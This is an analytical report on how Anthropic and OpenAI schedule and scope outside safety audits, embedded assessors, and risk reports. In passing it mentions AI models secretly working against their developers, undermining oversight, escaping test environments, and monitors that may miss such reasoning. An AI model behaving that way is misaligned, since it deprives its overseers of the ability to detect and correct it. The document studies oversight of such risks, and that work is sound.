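Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's safety framework. Since version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, it has required risk reports, in which Anthropic describes the risks of its models, its safeguards, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Version 3.4, from July, includes these checks:

| Check | When | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
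| Risk report | Every three to six months | Anthropic's own experts |
| Internal review of how staff carry out the policy | "Regularly" | Not specified |
| Review of compliance with the main procedures | About once a year | An outside organisation |
| Outside review of a risk report | Under certain conditions | Reviewers whom Anthropic selects |
| Update on reported breaches of the policy | Every quarter | Anthropic, for its board |

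Anthropic must publish an extra risk analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks, either by working against its developers or by automating research.

This is a calendar with triggers, which suits fast-changing risks best. But the 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion about the internal model, not when staff begin to use it. The invented developer's rule is stricter because it requires new risk scores before wider internal use. Anthropic's deadline is for publication, though, and its staff may assess the model much earlier. In its next risk report, Anthropic must also discuss whether its decisions to use such models internally still seem reasonable.

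A risk report is not an audit. The people who write it work for Anthropic, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it. The outside reviews are closer to an audit, but Anthropic has to commission one of a risk report only if two conditions hold:

- The report covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.
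- The public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

The second condition makes sense because outsiders can review a report without an invitation if Anthropic publishes nearly all of it. The first condition sets a very high bar. A model that could not replace a research department might still break out of a test environment, and Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted report on it without any outside review. Anthropic (2026) explains that since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the board, has been able to request a review in such cases.

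The outside reviewers receive the report, almost unredacted, within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, so the comments could arrive as late as 37 days after the directors received the report. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the outside review before the directors finish theirs. Reviewers must not disclose confidential details but may otherwise publish what they like. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them.

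Gomez and colleagues describe METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. In such a review, the company determines the subject because it writes the report. The reviewer can test the company's reasoning but will find it harder to notice what the company never investigated.

The yearly compliance review covers procedures, not what the policy calls "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its reports on time, but not that its safeguards were strong enough. The reviewer will also need to check which text applied on which date, because Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Version 3.3 changed the approach to the extra analyses.

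The first version of Anthropic's policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. But a short grace period would have dealt with a three-day delay. The longer interval is better only if rushed tests would have missed many more dangerous capabilities than thorough ones. This is the same trade-off as between deep and shallow audits.

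Anthropic also plans a form of continuous auditing. It wants to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. This goal is part of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic does not treat roadmap goals as hard commitments.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these organisations' tests included its hacking abilities and whether it would deceive its overseers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes agreements that bring four organisations inside the company.

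| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | What happens inside models during training | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Selected models, training records, flagged behaviour and approved staff | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Saved versions of the model, and records of its behaviour and monitoring | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and past results |
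| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks from early December |
| Publication | Two reports, after redactions | Findings as the work progresses | After redactions | One report on released models only, after redactions |
| Choice of topic | Agreed with OpenAI, building on Apollo's earlier research | Agreed with OpenAI, mainly to help its researchers | The agreement fixes the training run; METR sets priorities within it | Agreed with OpenAI |

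(Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.)

Transluce's pilot with OpenAI comes closest to auditing a safety process, because it examines how OpenAI tests its models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the unredacted report. Transluce plans a follow-up in early 2027, when it would also learn how test results influence release decisions.

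Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI. They will first examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, then whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable.

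Goodfire's role is closer to expert help than to audit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's researchers. That work may make the models safer, but an internal auditor would count it as part of the process being audited.

The initial assessments leave large parts of a safety programme uncovered. Of the processes on the invented developer's list, the four assessors would mostly examine capability evaluation and the monitoring of internal use. None of the assessments focuses on isolating agents or on incident response, the two processes that failed before the Hugging Face breach. The blogger thezvi adds, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

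METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour that would include internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. The two have provisionally agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but not on what it will cover. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September, before the agreements, the company published four areas it wanted assessors to work on and seven principles it wanted them to follow, including time to fix problems before publication.

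A company has good reasons to help choose what is audited, since it knows where its risks have changed. But managers may steer assessors away from a process they expect to perform badly, so OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would be better placed to settle the final list. The committee appears to have real authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that watches OpenAI's governance, quotes testimony that the committee has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, though it is not clear when or why.

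### The dispute over access

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

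OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance, but if one of them approaches Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule will probably keep an engineer from reporting a worry about their own manager.

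Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI keep out a true warning that Apollo cannot establish independently. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement.

### Embedded assessors and periodic audits

An assessor who works inside the company can notice a change the week it happens. A periodic auditor may not notice it for months, but depends less on the goodwill of the people being audited.

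The advantage of being on site depends on how long the assessor stays. Suppose an assessor spends the same four months of every year at a company and notices any new fault at once while there. A fault that arises at a random moment then goes unnoticed for 2.7 months on average. With six weeks a year, the average is 4.7 months, not much better than the six months for a single yearly check. OpenAI's pilots put assessors inside the company, but a six-week pilot is still close to a one-time check.

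Hosting assessors also takes staff time. Six assessors for four months is about 440 working days, compared with 525 days for all the invented developer's scheduled audits. If each assessor day took a quarter of a day from the evaluation team, hosting them would use up the team's whole yearly limit of 110 days. Embedded assessors therefore need direct access to logs and test records, so they don't have to ask engineers for everything.

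Independence is harder to maintain when evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced an embedded partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in mid-September 2026, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Accenture's evaluators will have employee-like access. Accenture also works with Anthropic to help businesses adopt its AI tools, and the companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest. Anthropic's framework bars reviewers of risk reports from having a financial interest in the company, but it is unclear whether a sales partnership would count as one, or whether Accenture will review those reports.

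A developer could combine embedded assessors with visiting auditors, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants, and have the visitors retest a sample of the embedded assessors' findings. The auditors who retest should not have worked at the company recently.

### Few assessors and little time

The field of outside evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI companies. Developers often give these evaluators 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra but got four, and reduced the scope of its work to fit. The evaluators' voluntary standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

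Legal duties may help outside assessors get access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms because they have all the bargaining power. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. But a law cannot quickly increase the number of qualified assessors. If every developer wants its audit in the same quarter, the audits will be shallow or late, so developers should book assessors well ahead and spread the work over the year.

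Funding affects independence too. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies either, but it has disclosed that free use of their models and work with unreleased ones give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. An assessor that refuses fees avoids one kind of pressure but depends on donors, who may not fund the same audit every year.

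Ties like these are hard to avoid in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, points out that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. Banning everyone with a connection would leave too few assessors. Disclosure, waiting periods between jobs and a second reviewer are more practical, and OpenAI's protocols for the pilots cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

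Assessors can use AI to get through more material, but its analyses can be unreliable. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had three people on site at OpenAI for six days after the Hugging Face breach, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that their AI agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes work on measuring how well automated monitors perform, which could eventually help auditors decide how far to trust such tools.

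Confidentiality limits what the public learns more than what the board learns. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though agents and theft of the weights pose risks before release. The board committee receives those results and can act on them, but customers, rivals and regulators cannot check whether it does.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

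OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI added that their misconduct went further than this and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns.

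The researchers call OpenAI's stated reasons a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he communicated with METR but gave no details, although talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang warns in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that other employees will conclude they could be next if they work closely with outside safety groups.

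Neither side has publicly described the alleged conduct in enough detail for an outsider to judge whose account is right. Companies have to protect secrets, and an employee can breach confidentiality while helping an assessor. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make audits less effective, because employees who don't know what their dismissed colleagues did wrong can't tell what is safe to say.

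If frightened engineers told the invented developer's auditors less, and the chance that an audit of isolation finds a fault fell from 70% to 50%, the formula's best interval between audits would shorten from 6.2 months to 4.9. The yearly total of audit work and harm from undetected faults would rise from 308 to 392 auditor-days.

A developer can reduce this fear by writing down, before the work begins, what employees may tell assessors. If a manager later accuses an employee of telling an assessor too much, the board's audit committee should hear the case, since the employee may have complained about that manager. As a related safeguard, Anthropic's framework lets staff choose who receives a report of a breach, including an executive who does not answer to the officer responsible for the policy.

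### Which parts of a schedule are visible

| Part of a risk-based schedule | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | Anthropic's risk reports and roughly yearly compliance review |
| Triggers | Anthropic's extra analyses of new models; OpenAI's tests before release |
| Unplanned reviews | METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI |
| Reports to the board | Transluce's full report; Anthropic's quarterly update on breaches |
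| List of auditable processes | Only the subjects of individual assessments |
| Risk scores, and intervals based on them | No clear example at the six companies |
| Longest permitted gap for each process | No clear example |
| Time held back for surprises | No clear example |
| Checks that repairs worked | Occasional descriptions after incidents, but no regular record |

The publicly visible parts of developers' audit schedules mostly concern models and whole frameworks. Anthropic's intervals, for example, apply to its risk reports and to its policy as a whole, so an outsider can't tell whether, or how recently, anyone has tested its incident response or its limits on access to model weights.

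A developer could publish more about its audits without helping an attacker. Once a year, the invented developer could list its eight processes and state whether an independent auditor had examined each one within the permitted interval. It could add how many serious findings were past their due date and how many audits it had postponed more than once. The list would not reveal any weak control, and readers could see from year to year whether the company was keeping to its schedule.
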